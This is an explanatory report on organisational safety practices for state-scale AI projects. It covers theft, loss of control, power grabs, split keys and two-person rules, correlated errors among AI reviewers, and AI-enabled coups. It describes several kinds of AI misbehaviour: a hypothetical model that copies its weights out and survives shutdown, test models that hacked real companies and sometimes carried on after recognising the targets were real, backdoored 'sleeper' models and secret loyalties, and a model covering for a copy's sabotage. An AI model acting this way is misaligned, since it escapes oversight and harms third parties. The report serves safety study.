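# Organisational safety practices for state-scale AI projects

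## What a state-scale AI project is and how it could fail

A state-scale AI project is an effort to build very capable artificial intelligence with resources comparable to those of a major national programme, whether a government, a company or a group of states runs it. Most plans for one aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people in every kind of mental work, or at superintelligence, which would be well beyond people at all of it. A project's organisational safety practices are the rules, offices and habits that determine who may copy the model, who must agree to a dangerous step, who can object and who can stop the work. They also largely determine whether anyone acts on the findings of technical research on making AI safe, which is a separate activity.

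By December 2026, the United States government had not announced its own project to build AGI. Private companies are doing that work, and they already spend on a scale that only states could once reach.

### The forms a project could take

The simplest form of state-scale AI project is a government programme. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines an extreme version, in which the US government brings all AGI development into a single project under its direct control. It might not have to nationalise any companies to do this. The Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of materials and services and compel companies to accept defence contracts, so the government could claim the necessary computers for its own project and leave nobody else able to train the most advanced models. Hastings-Woodhouse notes disagreement over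 whether the act allows this without Congress or the courts.

A government can also leave development with the companies and put them under contract or under its protection. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) treats the choice between nationalising the leading developers and contracting with them as an open question. The argument for protection is mostly about security. A company can hire guards and good engineers, but it has no intelligence service. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND Corporation report which found that stopping a determined state from stealing a model may be impossible without government help.

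Several states could instead pool their money and staff in an international body, as European governments did for particle physics when they founded CERN in 1954. The member states would have to agree on where to host the model and who can order it shut down. A body that included both the United States and China seems unlikely for now. President Donald Trump said on 29 September 2026 that he did not want to work with Xi Jinping on governing AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. People also disagree about whether the world would be safer with one project or with several, but most of the practices this report covers would matter either way.

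### Training, weights, alignment and internal deployment

Training turns data and computing power into an AI model. The developer starts with a network of many billions of numbers, feeds it examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Over trillions of words, the errors become small. Later rounds reward the model for completing tasks, such as writing a program that works. Nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line, and engineers cannot simply read it from the numbers, so they have to test the model to learn how it behaves.

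The numbers that training produces, called the model weights, are stored in a file. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model without repeating the work that produced it. Developers also hold algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished ideas about how to train or run models better. A researcher can remember these ideas and take them elsewhere without copying a file.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, including when nobody is checking. The last part is the hard one because a model can learn to do well on tests in ways its developers never wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. There is little agreement on how hard alignment is, and Hastings-Woodhouse cites the developer Anthropic as saying it could be anywhere from very easy to impossible.

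Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the project, for instance to write code or run experiments, before or without any public release. Safeguards that start at the product launch may come too late, because thieves can steal an unreleased model and insiders can misuse it. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that a sufficiently powerful model could escape control before its training has finished.

### Why companies already face a state's problems

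The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945, or roughly $35 billion at today's consumer prices. At its peak in 1944 it employed about 125,000 people, most of them building and running industrial plants. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year. That is around twenty times the Manhattan Project's inflation-adjusted cost, or about five times per company on average.

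The ratio somewhat overstates the relative scale of the companies' AI spending, because not all of the money goes on AI and the American economy has grown enormously. The bomb cost just under 1% of one year's national output in 1945, while $725 billion is a little over 2% now. Even so, the order of magnitude is clear. The AI workforce is probably smaller than the Manhattan Project's, because the companies' money buys chips, buildings and electricity, and a fairly small group of people can train a model with them. Each member of such a group has closer access to what is worth stealing than a typical plant worker at Oak Ridge did.

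The comparison with the Manhattan Project should extend little further than size. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, and at least one difference bears directly on safety practice. A spy who obtained the design of a bomb still needed uranium or plutonium, and so a vast industry, to use it, whereas one who obtains model weights needs a data centre, which he may be able to rent.

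### Where things stand in December 2026

The proposal for an American government programme became official in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. MeriTalk reported that this was the top recommendation of the commission's 32. Congress has not created such a programme. The commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has a chapter on China's bid to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to weights.

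Two newer federal efforts could be mistaken for AGI projects because of their names. The Department of Energy leads one of them, the Genesis Mission, which commentators have likened to the Manhattan Project. The mission aims to speed up science with AI and high-performance computing, and the department's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes what is being built as a "scientific platform". The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 projects in the first year. About 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and industry has committed another $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other resources, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Together, these commitments are about a hundredth of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026.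 The mission's director, Darío Gil, told FedScoop that money limits what it can do, and both chambers of Congress have rejected a White House request for a $1.2 billion budget for the department's AI and quantum office.

The other is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI, which an executive order of 29 September adopted, so the title does not refer to machines that surpass people. The Force is a task force that coordinates federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune. *Who is Jay Clayton?*, in the Financial Express, adds that it will not work as a research laboratory. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day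 clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to report on the risks of AI and the government's role. The report is therefore due in mid-February 2027.

The Force's powers over companies are less settled. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials expect the Force to leave risk management mainly to industry, and that the White House may extend it or transfer its functions to an agency. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the charter has members consider whether the law should require AI developers to tell the government about breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass their safeguards. It also reports the complaint of Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that the initiative lacks a lasting strategy backed by Congress.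 Members did not discuss new laws or rules at the first meeting.

On 5 November the Justice Department announced a still newer body with a narrower job, its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which will coordinate investigations and prosecutions that involve AI, including misuse by foreign states (National Law Review, *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*). Some members of Congress want a different approach. Representative Yassamin Ansari, for example, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence (Common Dreams, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*). American politics now includes a proposal to race, a policy of leaving the companies in charge and a demand to stop, but none of them yet comes with a plan for running a project safely.

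### Four ways to fail

**Theft or sabotage.** Harris and Harris describe a scenario that national security professionals told them was a real possibility. An American developer comes close to superintelligence. Chinese intelligence notices and copies what it needs to reproduce the work. It then sabotages the developer's remaining work in ways that look like bad luck or that it can deny, while Chinese companies use the stolen technology to build superintelligence themselves. This is a forecast, and much of the evidence for it is hard to check. Harris and Harris say that Chinese agents have "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American lab, and their claim that states regularly stole model weights comes from unnamed insiders. They also cite public cases, which are stronger evidence, including that of a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets for Chinese firms.

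**Loss of control.** People can no longer correct or stop the AI system. Suppose a project lets its model write most of the code for the next model, faster than the staff can read it. In training, the model has learned that it achieves more when nobody interrupts it. It copies its weights to computers outside the project, and when the engineers become suspicious and shut down the original, the copy keeps running. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that a sufficiently powerful model could copy itself out, speed up research beyond the point where people can monitor it, and manipulate its overseers. No such catastrophe has occurred, and its likelihood is disputed, but people inside the industry now worry about it too. Common Dreams reported that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has warned that humanity may lose control of AI that improves itself without constraint. Engineers usually make a technology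 safe by letting it fail and fixing it, but after a loss of control, nobody might be able to fix the system.

**Abuse of power by those in charge.** An AI that does exactly what the people in charge want can still be dangerous if they misuse it. For example, a president or chief executive could ask a few trusted engineers for a copy of the model that keeps no records, then use it to read political opponents' messages and find material for blackmail. An ordinary security service would need many officials for this work, some of whom would refuse or talk to a journalist. With a capable enough model, five people might be enough. Harris and Harris want an equivalent of the nuclear chain of command so that no person or group can wield the technology unchecked, and Hastings-Woodhouse includes internal power grabs among the emergencies a project should plan for. Guards who protect the model from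 foreign thieves may not prevent this kind of abuse, because the people responsible may well command them.

**Misjudgement by a small group.** This failure can happen even when everyone involved has good motives. Suppose a model cheats on some of its tests, and after engineers retrain it, they no longer detect any cheating. The model may have stopped, or it may still be cheating without getting caught. A dozen people with the right clearances must decide which is true, and an intelligence briefing puts a rival six months behind. They go ahead, and they are wrong. A specialist at a university could have told them why, but does not know that the question came up. This kind of pressure already exists. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told the Wall Street Journal on his appointment. He may be right, but a group that starts from that belief will tend to treat an ambiguous test result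 as a reason to continue.

The remedies for these failures conflict. Tight secrecy keeps out spies, but it also keeps out university specialists. A single commander can quickly stop a dangerous experiment, but can also quickly order an illegal one. Foreign theft is the danger governments understand best, but a project that defends only against it could make the other three failures more likely.

### Two blueprints and their limits

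Two documents from 2025 try to design a project that addresses these dangers. Both are set in the United States and hold that very powerful AI may arrive soon, but they disagree about what to do if it cannot be made safe in time. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier proposed grading projects on six dimensions.

Hastings-Woodhouse wrote her paper during a research fellowship, drawing on semi-structured interviews (in which the interviewer prepares questions but follows up freely) with experts in AI safety and governance. She asks how to limit the damage if the government centralises AGI development, and takes no position on whether it should or will. She proposes seven measures: channels for reporting bad news upwards, procedures for a pause, a board with binding authority, internal audit and risk monitoring, a division for geopolitics, a programme to verify international agreements,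 and a plan for research that AI itself carries out. Her proposals assume that AGI is likely to pose extreme risks unless its builders are cautious, and a reader who rejects that assumption will find many of them excessive. The interviews collect informed opinion about what should work, and no AGI project has yet tested the whole scheme.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that studies AI and national security, spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals, former special forces operators, researchers and executives at the leading AI companies, constitutional lawyers and builders of data centres. They also toured data centres with former special forces soldiers to look for weaknesses. This gave them a view of physical security and espionage that few writers on AI have. However, outsiders can verify little of what they heard, because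 many of the sources are anonymous and the published text has passages blacked out, with gaps of randomised length. Harris and Harris say that a key aim of the project must be an AI-powered "denial capability" to stabilise the strategic situation, but they redact its description, so the reader cannot judge whether the aim is worth the risk.

The two also disagree about speed. Harris and Harris accept that superintelligence may prove uncontrollable, but they consider the race with China already under way and want the project tied from the start to operations that disrupt its rivals. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants to keep authoritarian states from dominating through AI, but she wants the project's leaders to stay willing to abandon the race if the evidence turns against it, and to prepare the diplomacy this would require. Her option to halt loses much of its value if a rival would not stop too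 and no one could check whether it had. But if agreements can be verified, sabotaging the rival might destroy the best way out of the race.

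## Removing single points of failure

Neither blueprint would protect a project if one dishonest engineer could steal the model. A single point of failure is a person, component, supplier or assumption whose failure alone defeats a safeguard. A project can find many of these on paper, before anything goes wrong.

### How to find them

The usual method for finding single points of failure is fault tree analysis, which engineers at Bell Laboratories devised in the early 1960s to study the launch controls of the Minuteman nuclear missile. The analyst writes the event to prevent at the top of a page, for example "an outsider obtains the weights", then lists below it all the ways it could happen, and below each of those, what would have to fail first. The analyst joins failures with "and" if they must all happen together, or with "or" if any one of them is enough. A failure that can cause the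 top event on its own is a single point of failure.

To steal the weights, a hacker must get into the network, obtain the right credentials and move a very large file past the systems that monitor outgoing traffic. An administrator who runs the storage already has the credentials and may be able to turn off the monitoring, so the project depends on that person's honesty alone. Working through the tree may also reveal a forgotten backup copy that nobody monitors. A review that started from the list of existing safeguards would probably miss that copy, because none of them covers it.

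The same exercise finds weak points in research, testing and management:

| Single point of failure | What its failure allows | A second safeguard | What could defeat both |
|---|---|---|---|
| An administrator who can copy the weights | Theft, or a secret copy for someone inside | A decryption key that several people must release | The same administrator runs the approval software |
| One official who approves training runs | A dangerous run, through error, pressure or bad faith | A second approver who sees the raw test results | Both approvers answer to the same boss |
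| One alignment method | A model with the wrong aims that seems safe | Containment designed for a model that is not aligned | A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them |
| One testing contractor for several developers | The same mistake in every developer's tests | Each developer's own check of the test setup | A shared belief about who is responsible for isolation |
| One AI model that writes, reviews and monitors code | A flaw that passes every stage | A different model, conventional analysis tools and human review | Similar training data, or reviewers who defer to the AI |

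Alignment is the hardest of these to back up. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks it is unclear which alignment approach, if any, will work, and so wants a separate team for each. The teams could merge if one direction looked especially promising. Having separate teams is a sensible way to spread research risk, but it does not give the finished model two safeguards. The project will train its model with one method or a combination, and if that fails, the alternatives will still be only research. The backup has to be a different kind of safeguard, such as limits on what the model can access.

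Fault trees contain only the failures that somebody thought of. They also give little information about a leader who can overrule every safeguard they list, and who is therefore a single point of failure too.

### Why two safeguards are often worth less than they seem

If two safeguards fail independently, each with probability *p*, the probability that both fail is *p*². With *p* = 0.01, that is one chance in 10,000.

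Now suppose that a share *b* of each safeguard's failures has a common cause, such as a power cut or a bribed supervisor, that disables both at once. The probability of losing both is then about

*b·p* + ((1 − *b*)·*p*)²

The left-hand term covers failures from a common cause, and the squared term covers two separate failures coinciding. With *p* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.1, the total is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.00108. That is roughly eleven times the figure for independent safeguards, even though nine in ten of each safeguard's failures are independent of the other's.

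More than 90% of the remaining risk now comes from the common cause, so adding a third safeguard with the same weakness only lowers the risk from 0.00108 to 0.00100. Halving *b* with only two safeguards lowers it to 0.00059. A project that can fund only one improvement should usually make its safeguards less alike.

Nobody knows the right value of *b* for an AI project, and these numbers are illustrative. But anyone who multiplies small probabilities together to support a safety claim is assuming that *b* is zero, and a reviewer should ask them to justify that assumption.

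### The two-person rule

The US armed forces' two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. Each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a Minuteman control centre, two officers check a launch order against sealed codes and then turn their keys together, in switches too far apart for one person to operate. A second control centre must normally send its own launch command too. The rule protects against a rogue crew, but not against a rogue order from the president, who can order a launch alone.

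For model weights, the nearest equivalent is to encrypt the file and split the key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. Suppose any three of five people should be able to recover the key. The key becomes the point where a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each person receives a different point on the curve. Any three people can find the key because three points determine a parabola, but two people learn nothing because infinitely many parabolas pass through their points. Ideally, a secure machine combines the shares and sends the weights only to approved computers, and nobody holds the whole key. Anthropic listed two-party authorisation for access to weights among the security measures it announced in May 2025.

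A system can require more people to agree without becoming slower if it has spare key holders. Suppose each holder has a 1% chance of being willing to help a thief and a 10% chance of being unreachable. If there are two holders and both must agree, the chance that both are corrupt is one in 10,000, but the project cannot use its key 19% of the time. If there are five holders and the agreement of any three is enough, the chance that at least three are corrupt is about one in 100,000, and the key is unavailable less than 1% of the time.

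Training runs need a different mechanism. A large run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so the software that assigns chips to jobs can block any job above a set size until enough approvers have signed. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress give a board legal authority to approve or reject the training of new models. A researcher could still split a large run into smaller ones, or change the data after approval. Each approval should therefore cover a stated purpose, size and dataset, and lapse if any of them changes.

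The figures for key holders assume that people become corrupt independently, which is false when they conspire. In 1984, two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her after arranging to be on duty together. A project can make collusion harder by drawing approvers from different organisations and pairing them at random, but neither measure helps if one superior can give them all orders.

Routine approval is probably the more common problem. Suppose a careful approver misses 5% of bad requests. Two careful, independent approvers would miss 0.25%, but if the second signs nine in ten requests without reading them, the pair misses about 4.5%, hardly better than one person. In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Several people should have checked the warheads, but about 36 hours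 passed before anyone noticed the mistake.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a study of AI in software security, suggests two remedies for this kind of inattention. Reviewers should form a judgement before they see anyone else's verdict, and managers should slip known errors into the work to see who catches them. For example, a manager could plant a request to copy the weights to an outside server. An approver who is caught signing it will read the next request more carefully.

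Emergencies create pressure to suspend the two-person rule. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Air Force rushed its first Minuteman missiles into service at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. Staff put launch equipment and codes in the same place when they should have been kept apart, and for a time one person could physically have launched a missile. Many computer systems have a planned version of this shortcut, called "break-glass" access, which lets one person in during a crisis and sets off an alarm. This is useful in a real emergency, such as a data centre fire, but it also gives a thief a reason to cause one.

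### Can an organisation be reliable enough?

The Malmstrom case comes from *The Limits of Safety* (1993), in which the political scientist Scott Sagan tested two theories of accidents against the record of US nuclear forces.

Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, sets out the pessimistic theory. Perrow argued that if a system is both interactively complex and tightly coupled, small failures will inevitably combine to cause a serious accident, however careful the staff are. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another so quickly that there is little time to intervene. Safety devices can add to the complexity. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate that engineers had added for safety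 came loose, blocked the flow of coolant and caused a partial meltdown.

Perrow also argued that tightly coupled systems need strict central control, because there is no time for discussion, while complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise. These needs conflict in a system that is both. An AI project is very complex, since nobody can read a model's behaviour from its weights, and it becomes more tightly coupled as models start experiments and change code without waiting for people.

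The optimistic theory came from a group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, all of which did dangerous work with remarkably few disasters. Staff at these organisations trained constantly, reported their own errors and had overlapping duties. Authority also shifted with the situation, which partly answers Perrow's conflict. On a carrier, officers give the orders in quiet periods, but experienced specialists make many decisions when the deck is busy, and a junior sailor who sees danger can stop a landing.

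An AI project may have fewer chances to learn from mistakes than these high-reliability organisations had. A carrier crew launches and recovers aircraft day after day and learns from thousands of small mistakes, but a project may train its most dangerous model only once. The Berkeley group also chose organisations with good records, so its work shows what such organisations have in common but not how many others did the same things and failed.

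Sagan expected nuclear forces to be a favourable case for the optimists, because no accident had ever caused a nuclear detonation, but he found a long list of near misses. Late on 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an Air Force site in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, which was the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway, flashing his lights, to stop them.

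Some dangers came from the backups themselves. The Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, so that if the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the base still existed. In January 1968, one of these bombers crashed a few miles away carrying four hydrogen bombs. If one had detonated, the radar, the bomber and the base would all have gone silent at once, just as they would in a Soviet attack.

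Sagan argued in a 2004 article on security at nuclear sites that extra layers of protection can share a hidden weakness, make each person less careful because someone else is also checking, and encourage managers to take risks they would otherwise refuse. The space shuttle *Challenger* had two rubber seals in each booster joint. Managers tolerated damage to the main seal partly because they trusted the backup, until cold weather disabled both in 1986. Adding armed guards can also increase the danger. If one guard in 1,000 is a potential traitor, a force of 100 has almost a 10% chance of containing at least one.

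La Porte and Rochlin defended the Berkeley work by saying that they had described how some unusual organisations work and had never claimed that accidents were impossible. Defenders also noted that Sagan's cases ended without a nuclear explosion, sometimes because another person caught the error, as at Volk Field. Nancy Leveson and colleagues later criticised both camps for treating safety as a matter of reliable parts. In many modern accidents, every component works as designed and the danger comes from how the components interact, so a spare component does not help.

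I find this last objection more useful than the argument about whether accidents are inevitable, because Sagan's arithmetic about guards leads to a practical rule. Adding a second administrator reduces the risk of theft if both must agree before anyone can copy the weights, but increases it if the second can copy them alone. An organisation chart may not show which arrangement is in place.

### When AI models check each other

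A project might give the second person's job to an AI model. That is a weak safeguard if the same model did the work, and Ghanem uses a result from 1980s software research to show why. Let *w* be the chance that the writer leaves a flaw in a piece of code, and *m* the chance that the reviewer misses it. The chance that a flaw gets past both is the average of *w* × *m* over all the code, which works out as

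average of *w* × average of *m* + covariance of *w* and *m*

The covariance is positive when the writer tends to make mistakes in the same code that the reviewer finds hard to judge. Suppose that a tenth of the code is hard. The writer leaves flaws in 20% of the hard code and 1% of the rest, and the reviewer misses 60% of the flaws in the hard code and 10% of those in the rest. Flaws then survive review in 1.29% of the code, about three times the 0.44% obtained by multiplying the writer's and reviewer's average rates.

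A project can check for this by planting flaws from another source and seeing whether the reviewer misses more of the writer's own flaws than of the planted ones. In the example, the reviewer would miss 15% of flaws planted at random but 44% of the writer's own. Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has yet measured the effect directly across writing, defending and testing code.

Using a model from another company helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

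Newer models show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the paper's measure, the three supplied about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Leading models from different companies shared errors about as often as Google's Gemini models did with one another.

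Voting gives mixed results. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%, although at least one model was right on 98% of the questions. Voting worked better in programming. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which 27 people separately wrote the same missile-defence program and their versions often failed on the same inputs. The new study used 48 versions written by AI agents. On a million test cases, two or more versions failed together 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Even so, a vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

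In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested voting among five programs across 224 programming problems. Voting achieved 44% of the gain it would have given if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when one model had written all five.

Checking models in pairs can also understate the risk that all of them fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models all missed the same maths problem 5.2% of the time, about twice the rate predicted from their pairwise correlations. That estimate rests on only 17 problems.

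However, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.12) between the errors of Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks, although most of the other models it tested made very similar errors. Whether two models make independent errors therefore seems to depend on the models and the task, so a project would have to measure this on its own work and again after each update. All these experiments concern unintentional mistakes, so a model that deliberately let a copy's sabotage pass would be a worse reviewer than the figures suggest.

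Less capable models can be useful here because their errors differ. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small, openly available ones. But a mixed panel of 11 models still scored slightly below the three leading models on one of the two test sets, because independent errors do not make up for poor judgement. Conventional tools that check code for specific faults, such as memory errors, do not share a language model's blind spots. They cannot check whether the code does what the project needs, so people still have to.

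### One contractor, four developers

In 2026, a shared supplier caused problems at several companies that had their own safety teams. The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* reports that Irregular, a Tel Aviv start-up with roughly 45 employees, tests unreleased models for hacking ability. Irregular places a model in a simulated network and tells it to attack a fictional company.

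In one test, a model had to help a malicious employee reach a fictional company's production database. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the company's name matched a real internet domain, which staff had not noticed, and that the test environment had internet access. Some models went to the real site, took it for part of the exercise and broke in. Either an unused name or a closed network could have prevented this alone, but Irregular was responsible for both safeguards and neither was in place.

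Meta disclosed its case on 5 August. It said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a model internet access, and that the model then exploited a weakness in another company's service (Pardesi and Dey, 2026, *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company*). Irregular called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed the week before.

Google's case happened in May but became public only in September. Gemini got into three companies' systems, guessing a password in one case and finding credentials in public repositories in the other two, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google said the model stopped each time it identified the company as real. Google also said it had seen no need for a public announcement because Gemini had done no damage. It made sure the three companies knew.

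Anthropic and OpenAI were also affected, bringing the number of known developers to four. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had compromised a total of three real organisations. In four of those runs, Claude found evidence that its target was real and carried on. Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* reports that OpenAI named Irregular in an update on 4 August. The Irregular test appears to have been separate from the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. The Irish Times also links Irregular to that attack, but Pardesi and Dey attribute OpenAI's breach to an agent that found an unknown vulnerability.

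Other clients may have been affected. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company would not answer when asked about this in August. Irregular claims in its own account, which The Blaze dates to 14 August, that it waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google had not yet confirmed anything.

Irregular says the incidents occur in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. The company runs thousands of simulations before a model's release, so it should still expect such incidents eventually. It has since disabled the test, expanded manual review of what models do and promised to recheck invented names before each run.

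Hiring a second contractor would reduce the dependence on Irregular, but it would also give another outside firm access to unreleased models and give spies another place to look for them. Before each test, a developer can also run a short program inside the environment that tries to reach the internet, and cancel the test if the program succeeds. This check doesn't require the developer to share anything.

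## Who commands the project and what limits them

Network checks, split keys and second approvers work only while a project's leaders leave them in place. The need for willing staff has traditionally limited leaders too, but AI could make that limit much weaker.

### Why refusal may count for less

In August 1991, the Soviet defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB joined a plot to take power in Moscow. They needed troops to storm the Russian parliament building. Officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused, other units hesitated, and the coup collapsed within three days.

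Suppose an illegal operation needs *n* people, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing or exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.95 to the power *n*, which is about 0.6% for 100 people and 77% for five. A leader who picks the five for their loyalty would have an even better chance. If AI systems can do the surveillance, hacking and planning that once needed the other 95, the leader no longer has to persuade those people.

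An AI model can refuse too, and developers train their models to decline many harmful requests. But whoever controls the training can remove the refusals. Copies of a model also tend to respond the same way, so a leader who gets one copy to obey can probably get the others to obey. Developers also make "helpful-only" versions for testing, which follow instructions without the usual training to refuse.

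Very few people could end up with access to a leading model. A researcher told Harris and Harris that OpenAI's most secret work might one day involve only its president, Greg Brockman.

### How a small group could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes the danger in the most detail. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in skills useful for seizing power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. It identifies heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as the most likely plotters, and argues that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

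One risk factor is an AI workforce that openly answers to a single person. Today, even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers. A head of state could insist that military robots put presidential orders above the law, and the country might rush the robots into service because of rivalry with other countries before anyone had fixed this. Strikes would also be less effective if AI could do the strikers' jobs.

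A chief executive could also create a secret loyalty by having AI systems train the next model to serve him while appearing to serve everyone. That model could pass the loyalty on to its successors until one of them ran military equipment. Nobody has shown that a loyalty can survive being passed on like this, but researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that they had trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Further safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Acting on a secret loyalty would take much more judgement than reacting to a date, so the experiment shows only that training can hide a simple instruction.

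The last is exclusive access to the most capable systems. A few people could use them to develop weapons without a large staff, take over robots the armed forces already use, or find weaknesses in a constitution. They might not need to control the whole army. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

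These risks reinforce each other. An executive with exclusive access can more easily hide a loyalty, because outside inspectors would be using weaker models to look for it.

The proposed remedies are meant to put more people and institutions between a leader and the model. Developers would write rules against helping with coups into their models' specifications, have independent groups test whether the models follow them, and search models, training data and code for hidden loyalties. Security would have to stop senior executives as well as outsiders. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers, prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup, and build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive.

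Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar admit that a powerful leader could dismantle many of these measures. But they argue that some, such as terms of service that a supplier enforces through software, cannot be removed by one person acting alone. They also think leaders are less likely to consider a coup if they never see an easy opportunity.

Readers of the report's online summary raised other objections. One suggested that leaders who feared a coup might install allies to supervise AI companies and call this prevention. That is a good reason to judge a proposed safeguard by who appoints the supervisors. Another reader worried about hackers, who could alter a model's training or impersonate a trusted official without holding a leadership position. A third asked why developers train helpful-only models at all. Someone conceded in reply that developers could probably make such models only for particular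 tests and then delete them.

People also disagreed about whether preventing coups might make things worse. Suppose a human dictatorship would destroy 10% of the future's value, an AI takeover would destroy all of it, and the chance of an AI takeover is 20%. A coup that was certain to prevent the takeover would lose 10% of the future's value and avoid an expected loss of 20%. But the plotters would have to rely on their AI to take power, with few humans available to supervise it. If the AI then handed them control, it was probably already obedient, so the coup prevented little. The sceptics answered that a disobedient AI might keep a human ruler for a while as a front.

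This dispute makes no difference to most safeguards, since audits, monitoring and protection against insiders reduce both dangers. It matters more when developers decide whom a model should obey. A model that refuses illegitimate orders is harder to use in a coup, but it may also refuse a legitimate correction if it misjudges the situation.

### Controls on how leaders use the model

Harris and Harris consulted specialists in nuclear deterrence on how to command a superintelligence project. They mostly set out the questions its designers must answer, such as how many people must independently approve a major decision and which decisions count as major. Their proposals build on the two-person rule, but a project also needs a list of the decisions that such a rule covers, because without one a leader can call almost any step routine. The list could include training at a new scale, copying the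 weights, removing a model's refusals and changing whom the model obeys.

Some decisions have to be made before a committee can meet. The specialists told Harris and Harris that presidents have sometimes delegated nuclear launch authority to commanders so they could respond quickly. An AI project might likewise let its cyber defenders act within minutes of an attack. Their standing orders should state which systems they may touch and when the permission expires, so that they can't use the emergency power to bypass everyone else.

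Instructions to an AI model are harder to check than nuclear launch orders, because a launch crew has few choices while someone using a model can type anything. The computers running the model could accept only instructions digitally signed by both the user and an approver, much as launch equipment accepts only valid codes. The signatures would prove who authorised an instruction, but not what the model would do with it. For example, a request to find weaknesses in a network could serve defence or attack.

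The volume of requests is another problem. If 1,000 staff each gave the model 100 instructions a day, spending one minute reading each instruction would take more than 200 full-time reviewers. A project could require human approval only for requests that give the model new access, large amounts of computing power or permission to act outside the project. Another AI could screen the rest, but then whoever controlled that AI would control much of the review.

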